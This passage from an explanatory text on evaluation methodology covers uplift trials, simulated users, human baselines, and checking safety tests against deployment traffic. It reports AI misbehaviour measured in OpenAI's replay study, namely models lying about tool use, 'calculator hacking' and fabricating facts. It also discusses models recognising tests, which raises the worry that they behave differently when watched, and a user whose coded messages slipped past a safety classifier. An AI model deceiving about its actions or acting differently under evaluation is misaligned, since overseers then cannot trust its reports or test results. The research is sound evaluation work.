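Khalaf and colleagues tried the method on LMArena votes grouped by language and HUMAINE votes grouped by ethnicity. On held-out votes, robust lotteries raised the win rate in the groups where it had been lowest and lowered it modestly where it had been highest. On LMArena, the ordinary lottery put nearly all its weight on Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the robust one gave some to models such as o3 and Llama 4 Maverick.

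A company that knows each user's language can do better by choosing a model or lottery for each language separately. In the example, that would guarantee 50% in both groups. The robust lottery is more useful when the company can't tell users apart, or for drawing up a shortlist of models worth testing further.

The evaluator also has to decide how wrong the group shares might be. Khalaf and colleagues measure this with a number $\rho$, the largest fraction of users who might belong to different groups from those the data suggest. For $K$ groups and $n$ votes, they show that

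$$\rho=\sqrt{\frac{K}{n}}+\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}$$

is large enough with probability at least $1-\delta$. With four groups, 10,000 votes and $\delta=0.05$, it comes to about 0.05. But the proof assumes that the voters are independent draws from the population of interest. Visitors to a public voting site aren't, so the true shares could easily be off by far more than 5%. A larger $\rho$ would allow for that, but not for Spanish speakers who vote having different tastes from Spanish speakers who don't.

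## Trials and baselines with recruited participants

Ratings show which answers people like, but not whether those answers help them get anything done. To find out, researchers run trials that compare people's results with and without an AI system, either in separate groups or on separate occasions. The difference is the system's uplift. Trial participants come from pools much like those that supply raters, but trials can demand far more of them. One trial below took up eight weeks of four-hour sessions, and another asked experienced programmers to do half their tasks without AI.

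### What randomisation can and cannot fix

Let $Y_i(1)$ be participant $i$'s result with AI and $Y_i(0)$ their result without it. The effect of AI on that participant is $\tau_i=Y_i(1)-Y_i(0)$. Researchers see only one of the two results, and in a randomised trial chance determines which. Because assignment doesn't depend on skill or motivation, the groups with and without AI are alike on average, even in traits that nobody measured. The difference between their average results is therefore an unbiased estimate of the average $\tau_i$ among the participants.

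The coin flip comes after recruitment, however, so it can't make the participants typical. Meng's formula gives the resulting error if the outcome is the effect itself:

$$\bar\tau_n-\bar\tau_N=r_\tau\times\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}\times s_\tau.$$

Here $r_\tau$ is the correlation between taking part and the size of the effect, and $s_\tau$ is how much the effect varies across the population. If AI saves everyone the same 20 minutes, $s_\tau$ is zero and any volunteers will do, however unusual they are. Recruiting only fast workers is also harmless if AI helps fast and slow workers equally, because the groups with and without AI will both be made up of fast workers.

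A trial can misjudge the average effect of AI when the effect varies and is unusual for the people or tasks in the trial. Suppose AI saves 30 minutes on half of all programming jobs and adds 10 minutes to the other half, for an average saving of 10 minutes. If four-fifths of the jobs in a trial are of the second kind, the trial will find that AI adds an average of two minutes per job.

### METR's first trial with programmers

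*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reports a trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. Sixteen programmers completed 246 tasks in open-source projects they already worked on. They listed the tasks in advance, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Each programmer worked both with and without AI, so differences in skill between programmers did not distort the comparison.

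Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted that AI would shorten the tasks by just under 40%.

The raw averages differed by 34%. By the programmers' advance estimates, the tasks assigned to the AI group were slightly harder, and Becker and colleagues corrected for this. Randomisation balances the groups only on average, so a trial with 246 tasks can still have some imbalance.

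METR recruited an atypical group of programmers through its professional networks, Reddit and the contributor lists of popular projects. Fifty-one expressed interest, and METR narrowed them down to about 20 who had a long record in their project and could take part. Several of those dropped out early. The remaining 16 had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. The slowdown seemed worse on the kinds of task a programmer knew well. Becker and colleagues therefore warn against generalising, and consider their results compatible with large gains in new projects or unfamiliar code.

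The tasks were also a selected sample. METR asked for tasks of two hours or less, and one programmer described them as "sampled from the small end" of normal work. Reviewing other people's code and discussing designs didn't count as tasks. It's unclear which way this biases the result, because small, well-defined tasks are easier for AI but also for an expert working alone.

Heavy users of AI had a reason not to take part, because they couldn't use it for half their tasks. Nobody raised this during recruitment, but one participant said afterwards that it would probably keep them out of another round. Comparing subgroups within the trial couldn't show how much this mattered. At first, only one participant appeared to have more than 50 hours of experience with Cursor, and AI seemed to speed that person up by about 25%. A second participant later reported having had over 100 hours all along,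 and including that person's tasks reduced the apparent gain to roughly zero.

Another participant writes in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that a slowdown is plausible for "a selected kind of tasks" with early-2025 models, and objects mainly to interpreting the result more broadly. That view seems right. The trial is good evidence about experts working on large, familiar projects, and it also shows that people can be badly wrong about whether AI is saving them time.

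### Programmers who won't work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025. The trial had 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks in 143 projects (METR, 2026). Ten of the programmers came from the first trial, and the other 47 worked on a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones.

| | Change in time when AI is allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 programmers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
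| Second trial, 10 returning programmers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new programmers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The returning programmers seem to have gone from a slowdown to a speed-up. But the intervals in the first two rows overlap, the first row includes six people who didn't return, and the tasks were different. METR thinks AI probably did help programmers more by early 2026, but it bases this mostly on conversations with participants. It calls the trial itself only very weak evidence for the size of the change.

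By then many programmers had got used to AI agents that carry out whole tasks, and more of them refused to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so they gave up less money by refusing. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% told METR they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

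METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true speed-up, because the missing people and tasks are those with the highest expected gains. This argument depends on people knowing roughly where AI helps most. Programmers in the first trial misjudged the average effect, but someone can overestimate every gain and still know which tasks gain most. If the programmers knew this, including the missing tasks would have raised the average.

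Other problems arose after randomisation. Some programmers abandoned tasks once they learned that they couldn't use AI, and one completed none of their no-AI tasks. Holding back a task before randomisation makes the trial's tasks less typical but keeps the two groups comparable, whereas abandoning tasks afterwards can bias the comparison. If people mostly abandon the tasks that would be slowest by hand, the remaining no-AI tasks will be unusually quick, and the trial will underestimate how useful AI is. Timing was also unreliable for people who worked on something else while an agent ran.

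### Guessing at the missing tasks

An outside analyst reanalysed METR's published data to estimate how much the missing tasks and people might matter. The estimated speed-up was 6% over the whole sample, 12% for tasks that programmers had expected AI to shorten by at least an hour, and 5% for the rest. The higher figure for those tasks gives METR's argument some support, although the analyst chose the one-hour cut-off partly because it produced a large difference. The programmer who gained most had an estimated speed-up of 25%.

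The analyst then assumed that half of all tasks and half of all programmers were missing from the trial. The missing tasks would have a speed-up seven points higher than the others, and the missing programmers would all resemble the one who gained most. Including the missing tasks raises the average speed-up from 6% to 9.5% for the programmers in the trial, and from 25% to 28.5% for the missing ones. The average across both groups is then 19%. The original analysis gives about 20%, presumably because it used unrounded figures.

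Half is probably too high. METR's 30% to 50% is the share of programmers who held back *some* tasks, and METR thinks this selection affected only a minority of programmers and a minority of tasks. If half the programmers each held back a fifth of their tasks, only a tenth of the tasks would be missing. It also seems generous to assume that everyone who stayed away would have matched the top result among 57 people.

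On the other hand, the missing tasks could be unlike anything in the data. A job that takes two hours instead of 20 has a 90% saving, and no adjustment based on the submitted tasks would suggest a figure like that. The answer changes a great deal with these assumptions:

| Assumption | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|
| Half of tasks and half of programmers missing, with the reanalysis's effects | 19% |
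| A tenth of tasks and a fifth of programmers missing, with the same effects | 10.5% |
| A fifth of all work missing, with a 90% saving on it | 23% |

The last row treats programmers' forecasts as accurate, but the first trial gives good reason to doubt them. The analyst presented the 20% as a rough illustration that leans towards high speed-ups, not as a best guess. It shows that METR's 4% and 18% could easily be too low, but the data can't show by how much.

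METR has considered several new designs. Shorter trials with higher pay might persuade more people to accept working without AI. Randomising people instead of tasks would remove the incentive to hold back particular tasks, but people who dislike giving up AI for half their work would dislike giving it up entirely even more. METR could also set the tasks itself, but then the tasks would no longer be a sample of programmers' real work.

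A survey can reach the heavy users who avoid the trials, because respondents don't have to work without AI. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, whom it calls a convenience sample, how much AI had increased the value of their work. The median answer was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. For speed, it was 3 times. Only about 2% of the people contacted by email replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. METR's own staff, who know the results of the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. Two of them had published the work in question, and METR is confident that both overstated their gains. The survey relies on the kind of self-assessment that the first trial found to be about 40 percentage points too optimistic.

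### Novices in a biology laboratory

A trial for a safety assessment has a harder sampling problem, because the people it is about won't volunteer. Developers and governments want to know whether AI could help an untrained person do dangerous laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. All could use the internet, and a random half could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Participants worked alone on five laboratory tasks over the summer of 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions.

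Three of the tasks formed the core sequence. In the group with models, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed it, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the group without.

The completion rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, but the confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with either a large decrease or a large increase. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% and 40%. They calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

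Other results suggest a modest benefit. People with models tended to get further through the steps and did better on four of the five tasks, though none of the four differences was statistically significant. Hong and colleagues afterwards added an analysis that pooled all the tasks. It estimated that models multiply the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore fair evidence against a very large average benefit for such people, but not against a moderate one.

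The statistical significance of one result also depended on who was counted. Among all 153 participants, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded at one task, compared with 55.3% of the group without, a difference that narrowly missed significance. Among the 128 who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the difference was significant. The analysis of all 153 is safer because attendance came after random assignment. If people without a model were more likely to give up when they struggled, for example, the regular attenders in the two groups would no longer be comparable.

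Hong and colleagues recruited participants around Boston through universities, social media, recruitment platforms and community events. Participants had to be free for the whole study, which ruled out most people with a full-time job. They were novices in the laboratory but not typical of the public, since 81% were undergraduates, half studied biology or a related science, and another third studied other sciences or engineering.

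The people of concern in a misuse assessment differ from the trial's participants and are mostly unknown. They might be more determined than people paid by the hour and might have more time, money or help. The trial blocked email and messaging so that participants couldn't ask anyone for help. It also supplied the laboratory and materials, which someone acting alone would have to find. These differences don't all bias the result in the same direction. Unlimited time would probably raise success rates both with and without a model, so the uplift could grow or shrink. For one task, Hong and colleagues checked whether the benefit depended on reasoning ability or prior experience and found no clear sign that it did. But everyone in the trial was a novice, so this is weak evidence about people with real training.

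For a misuse assessment, the average may also matter less than the rare person who gets exceptional help. If one novice in 200 could get such help, a group of 77 would contain no such person about 68% of the time. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case, partly because models and people's skill in using them keep improving.

### Members of the public with a medical question

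Recruitment is much easier when the target is the general public. For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 UK adults through Prolific and stratified each group to resemble the national population. Participants read about someone with symptoms, imagined being that person, and decided what kind of care to seek and which conditions might be the cause. Three groups could consult a chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly web searches.

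| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right kind of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full description | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |

The control group was better than the chatbot groups at naming a relevant condition and about as good at choosing care. The models nearly always recognised a relevant condition on their own, but they gave their users no measurable benefit.

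Information was lost in both directions between users and chatbots. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important details. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds to three-quarters of all conversations, well below their score when they were given the full description. Users then often left that condition out of their final answer, perhaps because the chatbots suggested about two conditions on average and only a third of the suggestions were right.

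Prolific members may be better than most people at using chatbots, in which case the public might do even worse. However, the participants weren't ill. Real patients can feel where it hurts and have more reason to keep asking questions, which could improve the conversations, but panic could make them worse. Dropout is less of a concern because the 101 people who left a scenario before finishing were spread fairly evenly across the four groups.

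The trial sampled far fewer tasks than people. Each group gave 600 answers, but to only ten scenarios, all about common conditions. Doctors had also revised the scenarios until they agreed on the right kind of care, which excluded cases on which doctors would disagree. The trial ran in 2024, and newer models would probably score higher on their own. The researchers don't know whether people using them would also do better.

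### Simulated users

Recruiting people is slow and expensive, so many evaluators have a second language model play the user. In the medical trial, simulated patients consulted the same chatbots 300 times. They named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right care 57.3% of the time, considerably better than the human participants.

The simulated patients were also poor at predicting which scenarios real people would find hard. If simulated patients did ten points better at choosing care in one scenario than in another, real people did only two or three points better on average. For naming conditions, the two groups' scores were unrelated. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and model, the simulated patients chose the right care either every time or never, while real people varied.

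Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, ran a larger comparison using τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles customer requests for an airline or a shop. They had 451 people and 31 simulators play the customer in the same 165 tasks with the same agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators.

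The agent appeared to perform better when most of the general-purpose models played the customer than when people did. This may be partly because the models tend to give all the details at the start and seldom complain. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite and 1% were short, compared with 15% and 29% for people. Using a more capable model didn't reliably narrow the gap with people. When Zhou and colleagues told a simulator to behave more like the people they had observed, some of its habits became more human, but its overall resemblance to people fell.

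Errors can also cancel out in an average. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) selected 18 of τ-bench's shop tasks so that the agent's success rates with simulated users were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, with an average of 50%. The average with American participants was close, at 45.2%, but the agent succeeded with 30.8% of people on the tasks where it always failed with simulated users, and with only 39% on tasks where its simulated success rate was 60%.

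Part of the first gap may come from how Seshadri and colleagues chose the tasks. They ran each task five times with a simulated user. An agent that succeeds at a task a fifth of the time will fail all five runs about a third of the time, so the agent would probably have done better on some of the "0%" tasks in a second set of simulated runs too. The new ImageNet photographs had the same problem. This problem can't easily explain the second gap, where people did worse than the simulation.

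Simulated users also represented some people better than others. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white speakers of Standard American English, almost exactly the simulated average, but only 39.4% of the time with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The difference remained after Seshadri and colleagues adjusted for age, education and experience with AI. The agent succeeded 43% to 46% of the time with young participants in India, Kenya and Nigeria, and the differences between countries weren't statistically significant. Most of these groups had about 40 people, so the study could have missed smaller differences.

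The participants in these two studies were also role-playing. They came mostly from Prolific and followed written instructions about what to ask for, so they had no real order to return. Real customers might be less patient or explain themselves less clearly, in which case the true gap could be larger.

Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulators for broad comparisons and then checking a smaller set of tasks with people. If evaluators choose that set at random, they can use prediction-powered inference to correct the simulated average. But if simulators distinguish hard tasks from easy ones as poorly as they did in the medical trial, the corrected estimate will be hardly more precise than one based on the human results alone.

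### Which humans "human-level" refers to

Evaluators also recruit people to provide a human baseline, a set of human results on the same tasks to compare with a model's score. The medical trial shows how much this comparison depends on who those people are. The models alone chose the right kind of care in 56.3% of cases, compared with about 43% for the participants. The models did better than the participants but worse than the three doctors whose unanimous answers formed the answer key. The doctors' perfect score is somewhat artificial, because they had revised the scenarios until they agreed.

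Evaluations differ widely in whom they recruit for comparison. GDPval compares models with professionals who have 14 years of experience on average. Most of the contractors METR timed on its tasks attended one of the world's top 100 universities. The maintainers of METR's own code were much faster than these contractors, while most adults couldn't finish a machine-learning task.

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), all then at Google DeepMind, propose a standard baseline for general intelligence. They divide cognition into ten abilities, such as memory, reasoning and social understanding, and would test each with several tasks. A demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education would do the tasks under the same conditions as the AI system. The result would be the percentage of those people that the system outperforms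 on each ability.

The education requirement could matter a lot near the middle of the range. Suppose a system outperforms exactly half of all adults, and a fifth of adults don't have an upper secondary education. If everyone in that fifth scores below the system, it outperforms only 37.5% of the remaining adults, even though its answers haven't changed. Burnell and colleagues give the reason that real work often relies on knowledge people acquire through formal education. Someone interested in what the whole adult population can do would choose differently.

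Burnell and colleagues also say that a system above the median on all ten abilities can match at least half of the sample. That is true of each ability separately, but not necessarily of all ten together. If the abilities were unrelated, a system exactly at the median on each would match or beat only about one person in a thousand on all ten. People who are good at one ability tend to be good at others, so the real figure would be higher, but still below half. The same profile could therefore support both the claim that a system is as good as a typical person at everything and the claim that nearly everyone can beat it at something.

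Crowdworkers may not try hard for a small payment, and if they rush, the low baseline will make a model look closer to human level than it is. For specialised work, a sample of ordinary adults is a poor comparison even if it represents the general population perfectly. Most of them would score near zero on a virology exam, so a model could outperform them without being useful to a virologist.

Readers can judge a comparison with humans only if they know who the humans were. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, asks developers to state how many people were in the baseline, what qualifications they had and how the developers recruited them. It also asks for the test conditions, including the resources participants could use. If developers have no human baseline, it asks them to explain why one wouldn't be appropriate or feasible.

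## Checking safety tests against real deployment traffic

Many safety tests need no participants. An evaluator sends a model a fixed set of prompts and counts the harmful or dishonest answers, often to predict how the model will behave after release. The target population for that prediction is the model's traffic, meaning all the conversations people will have with it after release. Developers keep records of past traffic, which they can use as an external reference for their safety tests.

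### Where safety prompts come from

*SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 144 open datasets for testing or improving the safety of language models. About half were written by hand, mostly by the researchers who published them. Another 18% came from templates. One dataset on social bias combines 26 sentence patterns with about 600 descriptions of people to make 459,800 test cases, so it is much less varied than its size suggests.

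Language models wrote every prompt in about a fifth of the datasets published since 2023. Of the 59 datasets from 2024, 34 took some or all of their prompts from older ones. A few datasets contain more natural conversations, with crowdworkers or with volunteers who entered contests to trick a chatbot. Nearly four-fifths of the datasets are entirely in English.

Röttger and colleagues found the datasets through their own reading, researchers' suggestions on social media, and the references in papers they already had. Their review is therefore also a convenience sample, and it leaves out the private tests that AI companies use.

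People who write test prompts usually have a particular failure in mind. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of 210 benchmarks, found that 81% test only for risks their designers defined in advance. Designers also write prompts of different lengths. *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks* (2025) compared five benchmarks and found median prompt lengths of 55 to 136 characters in three and over 700 in the other two.

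### Comparing test prompts with real ones

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compared AdvBench and HarmBench, two widely used sets of harmful requests, with 9,089 real queries from a public collection of chatbot conversations. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. Any set of prompts on a narrow theme would show some of this gap, because real queries cover so many topics that they probably don't resemble each other much either.

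The result shows that the two benchmarks don't represent ordinary use, but their designers meant them to imitate people with bad intentions. Kaur points out that the benchmarks could be far from ordinary queries and still close to real attacks, and that nobody has published a large enough collection of real attacks to check.

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) ran a mental-health chatbot called Ash and six general-purpose models on four published safety tests, then examined 20,000 randomly chosen users' conversations with Ash. Four of the six researchers work for Slingshot AI, the company behind Ash. On two of the tests, every model scored close to 100%, so those tests could no longer distinguish between them.

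Real users often expressed risk in ways that a test writer would be unlikely to invent. One user had agreed with Ash on a private code of shapes and colours for talking about self-harm. When the user later wrote only in the code, Ash's separate safety classifier didn't trigger.

A language model picked out possible mentions of suicide or self-harm in the 20,000 conversations, and clinicians read those that the safety classifier had missed. They confirmed 80 cases. Ash had provided crisis resources in 77 of them and failed to do so in three, all of which concerned self-harm without suicidal intent.

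The language model could have overlooked other cases, so clinicians also read 600 conversations chosen at random. Six involved suicide or self-harm, and Ash had provided crisis resources in all six. Stamatis and colleagues conclude that such failures occur in at most 0.5% of all conversations, at 95% confidence. That figure is correct but low, mainly because most conversations involve no such risk. In the conversations that did, Ash succeeded six times out of six, which is compatible with a failure rate as high as 39%.

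The study can't show how inaccurate the published tests were for Ash, because the tests and the audit measured different things. The test with the most varied results counted harmful content in answers, while the audit counted missing crisis resources. A direct comparison would require the tests and the audit to use the same definition of failure.

### Replaying real conversations with a new model

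OpenAI has developed a method that meets this requirement. It described an early version in December 2025 and a fuller one in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers cut off recent ChatGPT conversations after a randomly chosen user message and have the unreleased model write the next answer. Another model grades the answers for known kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, the same grader checks real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the rate of misbehaviour with the rate in the simulated answers.

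The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. OpenAI says that it first removed identifying information automatically and included only users who allow their data to be used. For GPT-5.4, the researchers replayed conversations that people had held with GPT-5.2, and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. These are some of the rates per 100,000 answers:

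| | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, predicted | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Support for extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The method correctly predicted that lying about tools would become about three times as common. Its worst error was on calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for something. The replays suggested that this would nearly disappear, but it became three times as common, and the observed rate was 21 times the prediction. The method also predicted that fabricated facts would fall by half, but they rose.

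Across 60 predictions for three releases, predicted and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a forecaster could get a high correlation just by knowing which problems are common. In every release, fabricated facts are far more common than support for extremism.

A harder test is to compare the replays with the assumption that rates won't change. For GPT-5.4, the replays were closer to the actual rate in 11 of the 20 categories, but no better overall. They did better where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and were closer in 8 of those 11 categories, but a developer can't know before release which categories will change that much.

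The replays outperformed OpenAI's older approach, which tests a new model on real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. GPT-5.4 gave unsafe answers to 21% of these prompts in the harassment category, while harassment occurred in only 0.06% of its answers to real users. The first figure is not an estimate of the second, but the older approach was also poor at showing whether rates rose or fell. In the 13 cases where a content category's rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the older approach got the direction right in 7 and the replays in 12.

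Prompts chosen because old models failed on them are a poor guide to what a new model will get wrong. GPT-5.4 passed all the old prompts on non-violent crime, but its observed failure rate was 11.4 per 100,000 answers. The researchers' best forecast from the old prompts was 0.7, while the forecast from the replays was 12.0.

The evidence for this advantage is weaker if we count only forecasts made before the release. Williams and colleagues registered their first GPT-5.4 forecasts in March 2026, then improved the method after the release and registered new ones before looking at the results. The advantage over the old prompts was not statistically significant in the first set ($p=0.13$) but was in the second, though less so after they corrected a mistake that had made the old prompts look worse ($p=0.047$).

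### Why the predictions missed

A prediction can be wrong because people talk to the new model about different things, or because the replay doesn't reproduce how the released product works. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. This removed the first cause, so any remaining difference from the observed rate had to come from the replay.

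Problems with the replay caused most of the largest errors. Without them, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect that the software they used to generate answers differed from the software behind ChatGPT, and say they have since fixed this. Even a perfect sample of conversations can therefore still give wrong estimates if the model runs under different conditions in the test than in deployment.

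Replays are harder still for agents, because an agent's next step depends on files and websites that may have changed. Running an unreleased agent on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues instead used a language model to simulate the tools, giving it the original conversation, a copy of the code and records of similar tool calls. Another model, given pairs of real and simulated work, picked the simulated one as real in 49.5% of pairs, compared with 11.6% when the simulator had none of this information.

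Replays can also reveal problems that nobody was looking for. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and an automated search of replayed conversations would have found it before that release. This is only one success, with a fairly common behaviour, because the researchers know of no other new kind of misalignment in ChatGPT over these releases.

Comparing predicted and observed rates can fail to reveal grading errors, because the same grader is used before and after release. If it misses half of all lies about tools, the two rates can agree perfectly and both be half the true rate.

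Researchers outside OpenAI can try the method on public data. Williams and colleagues used 100,000 WildChat conversations that people had with older ChatGPT models in 2023 and 2024. With this data, the typical error grew from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Predictions based on WildChat correctly identified which of two models would misbehave more in 64% of comparisons, slightly better than guessing.

### When a model can recognise a test

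Models can often distinguish test conversations from real ones. People usually worry about this because a model might behave differently when it detects a test. It is also evidence that the test conversations differ from real ones, because the model is acting as the classifier in a two-sample test.

In 2025, Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of how well models recognize tests, according to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), which builds on their work. They showed nine leading models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked whether each transcript came from a test. The best AUROC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents' work, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

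Li and colleagues, who include researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, tested 12 models on 746 newer transcripts. AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. For each of the three companies with closed models, the newest model scored highest.

Some of this apparent skill may come from the choice of real conversations. Models generally rated transcripts by Claude models as more realistic than those by other companies' models, and the identity of the model that wrote a transcript explained 11% of the variation in scores. A model might therefore score well partly by recognising another model's style. The real conversations also came from public collections, which Li and colleagues say are unlikely to match any company's traffic.

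OpenAI could check its tests against its own traffic. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify conversations. It labelled at least 98.9% of the conversations in each group of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of those from ChatGPT. The rate for the replayed conversations was much closer to the ChatGPT rate. Some of the real conversations that looked like tests came from users who were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

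Models sometimes remark, unprompted, that they may be in a test. According to Anthropic's system card (safety report) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, cited by Li and colleagues, the share of test runs with such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during training. In OpenAI's study, GPT-5.2's reasoning contained such remarks in 1.2% to 26.8% of alignment tests, depending on the type of test, and in 0.018% of real conversations. These figures are lower bounds on how often models recognize tests, since a model can notice a test without mentioning it.

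The large gap shows that tests and traffic differ, but, as with any two-sample test, it doesn't show that the difference affects the failure rate. GPT-5.2 mostly relied on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py. A model that writes faulty code in such a file may write the same faulty code for a customer.

Whether a model identifies a transcript as a test also depends on what it is asked. Li and colleagues showed transcripts from GDPval and a version of SWE-bench to GPT-5.4. It almost never identified them as tests when asked about the motivation behind them, but did so at least 89% of the time when asked about their origin. Those tasks apparently look like both real work and benchmark items.

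A model's failure to recognise tests is weaker evidence. The model may be bad at spotting the difference, and it judges one conversation at a time, whereas representativeness depends on the whole set. If an evaluator tested a model only on real conversations about cooking, each one would look real, but the set would contain nothing about medicine, money or weapons. OpenAI's replays look much like ordinary traffic, which is good evidence that the individual conversations are realistic, but it can't show that the set contains the right kinds of conversation in the right proportions.

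### What a test without failures can rule out

Suppose a share $p$ of all conversations ends in some serious failure. The chance that $n$ randomly chosen conversations contain no failure is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean result leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

If 10,000 random conversations contain no failures, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most about 0.03%. A system that handles 100 million conversations a day could still fail in 30,000 of them.

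The bound applies only to the traffic the evaluator sampled from. Suppose the test leaves out one context, such as conversations with attached files, that makes up 1% of the traffic. In the worst case, the model fails every time in that context, and the bound rises to $0.99\times0.03\%+1\%$, or about 1.03%, which is more than a million failures a day.

| Random conversations without a failure | Bound, nothing left out | Failures a day in 100 million | Bound, 1% of traffic left out |
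|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300,000 | 1.30% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30,000 | 1.03% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 300 | 1.0003% |

Testing a hundred times as many conversations makes the second column a hundred times smaller but hardly changes the last. Few people would believe that a model fails every time someone attaches a file. If the evaluator assumes a failure rate of at most 5% in those conversations, the bound for 10,000 conversations falls to 0.08%, or 80,000 failures a day. Most of that bound still comes from the untested context.

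Benchmark prompts are not a random sample of deployment traffic, so a clean benchmark result applies directly only to similar prompts. Kaur calculates that if a model gave no harmful answers to the 520 prompts in AdvBench, its failure rate on prompts of that kind would be below 0.57%. Using this result to limit the deployment rate requires an assumption about how the two rates are related. An evaluator could reasonably assume that AdvBench prompts are harder than ordinary requests, so the deployment rate should be lower. That may hold for most traffic, but Ash's classifier missed a message written in private code that contained no explicit reference to self-harm.

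Even the 0.57% bound holds only if the prompts are independent, but many benchmark prompts are variations on a few templates. In one of Kaur's examples, with 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1 between answers to the same template, 520 prompts carry about as much information as 150 independent ones. The bound then rises to roughly 2%.

### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

A model's answer to the same prompt varies, so a prompt that gets a safe answer once may get a harmful one on the thousandth try. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a paper mainly from Anthropic, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this variation to predict failures that haven't yet occurred. They estimate each test prompt's chance of causing a failure, rather than recording whether it caused one. They then look at how the highest chance grows as the number of prompts increases.

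Their forecast assumes that for large $n$, the chance $p_n$ for the most dangerous of $n$ prompts roughly follows

$$-\log p_n = C\,n^{-k},$$

where $C$ and $k$ are positive numbers estimated from the ten most dangerous test prompts. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts causes a failure once in $10^8$ tries and the worst of 1,000 does so once in $10^4$. The exponent has halved. If it halves with every tenfold increase, the worst of 10,000 prompts will cause a failure once in 100 tries, and the worst of 100,000 once in ten. A developer who saw no failures among 1,000 prompts would then have good reason to expect some after release.

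Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 requests for each substance. When they used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all combinations of sample sizes and models, 72% of forecasts were that close. The forecasts were too low about a third of the time, compared with nearly three-quarters for a simpler method.

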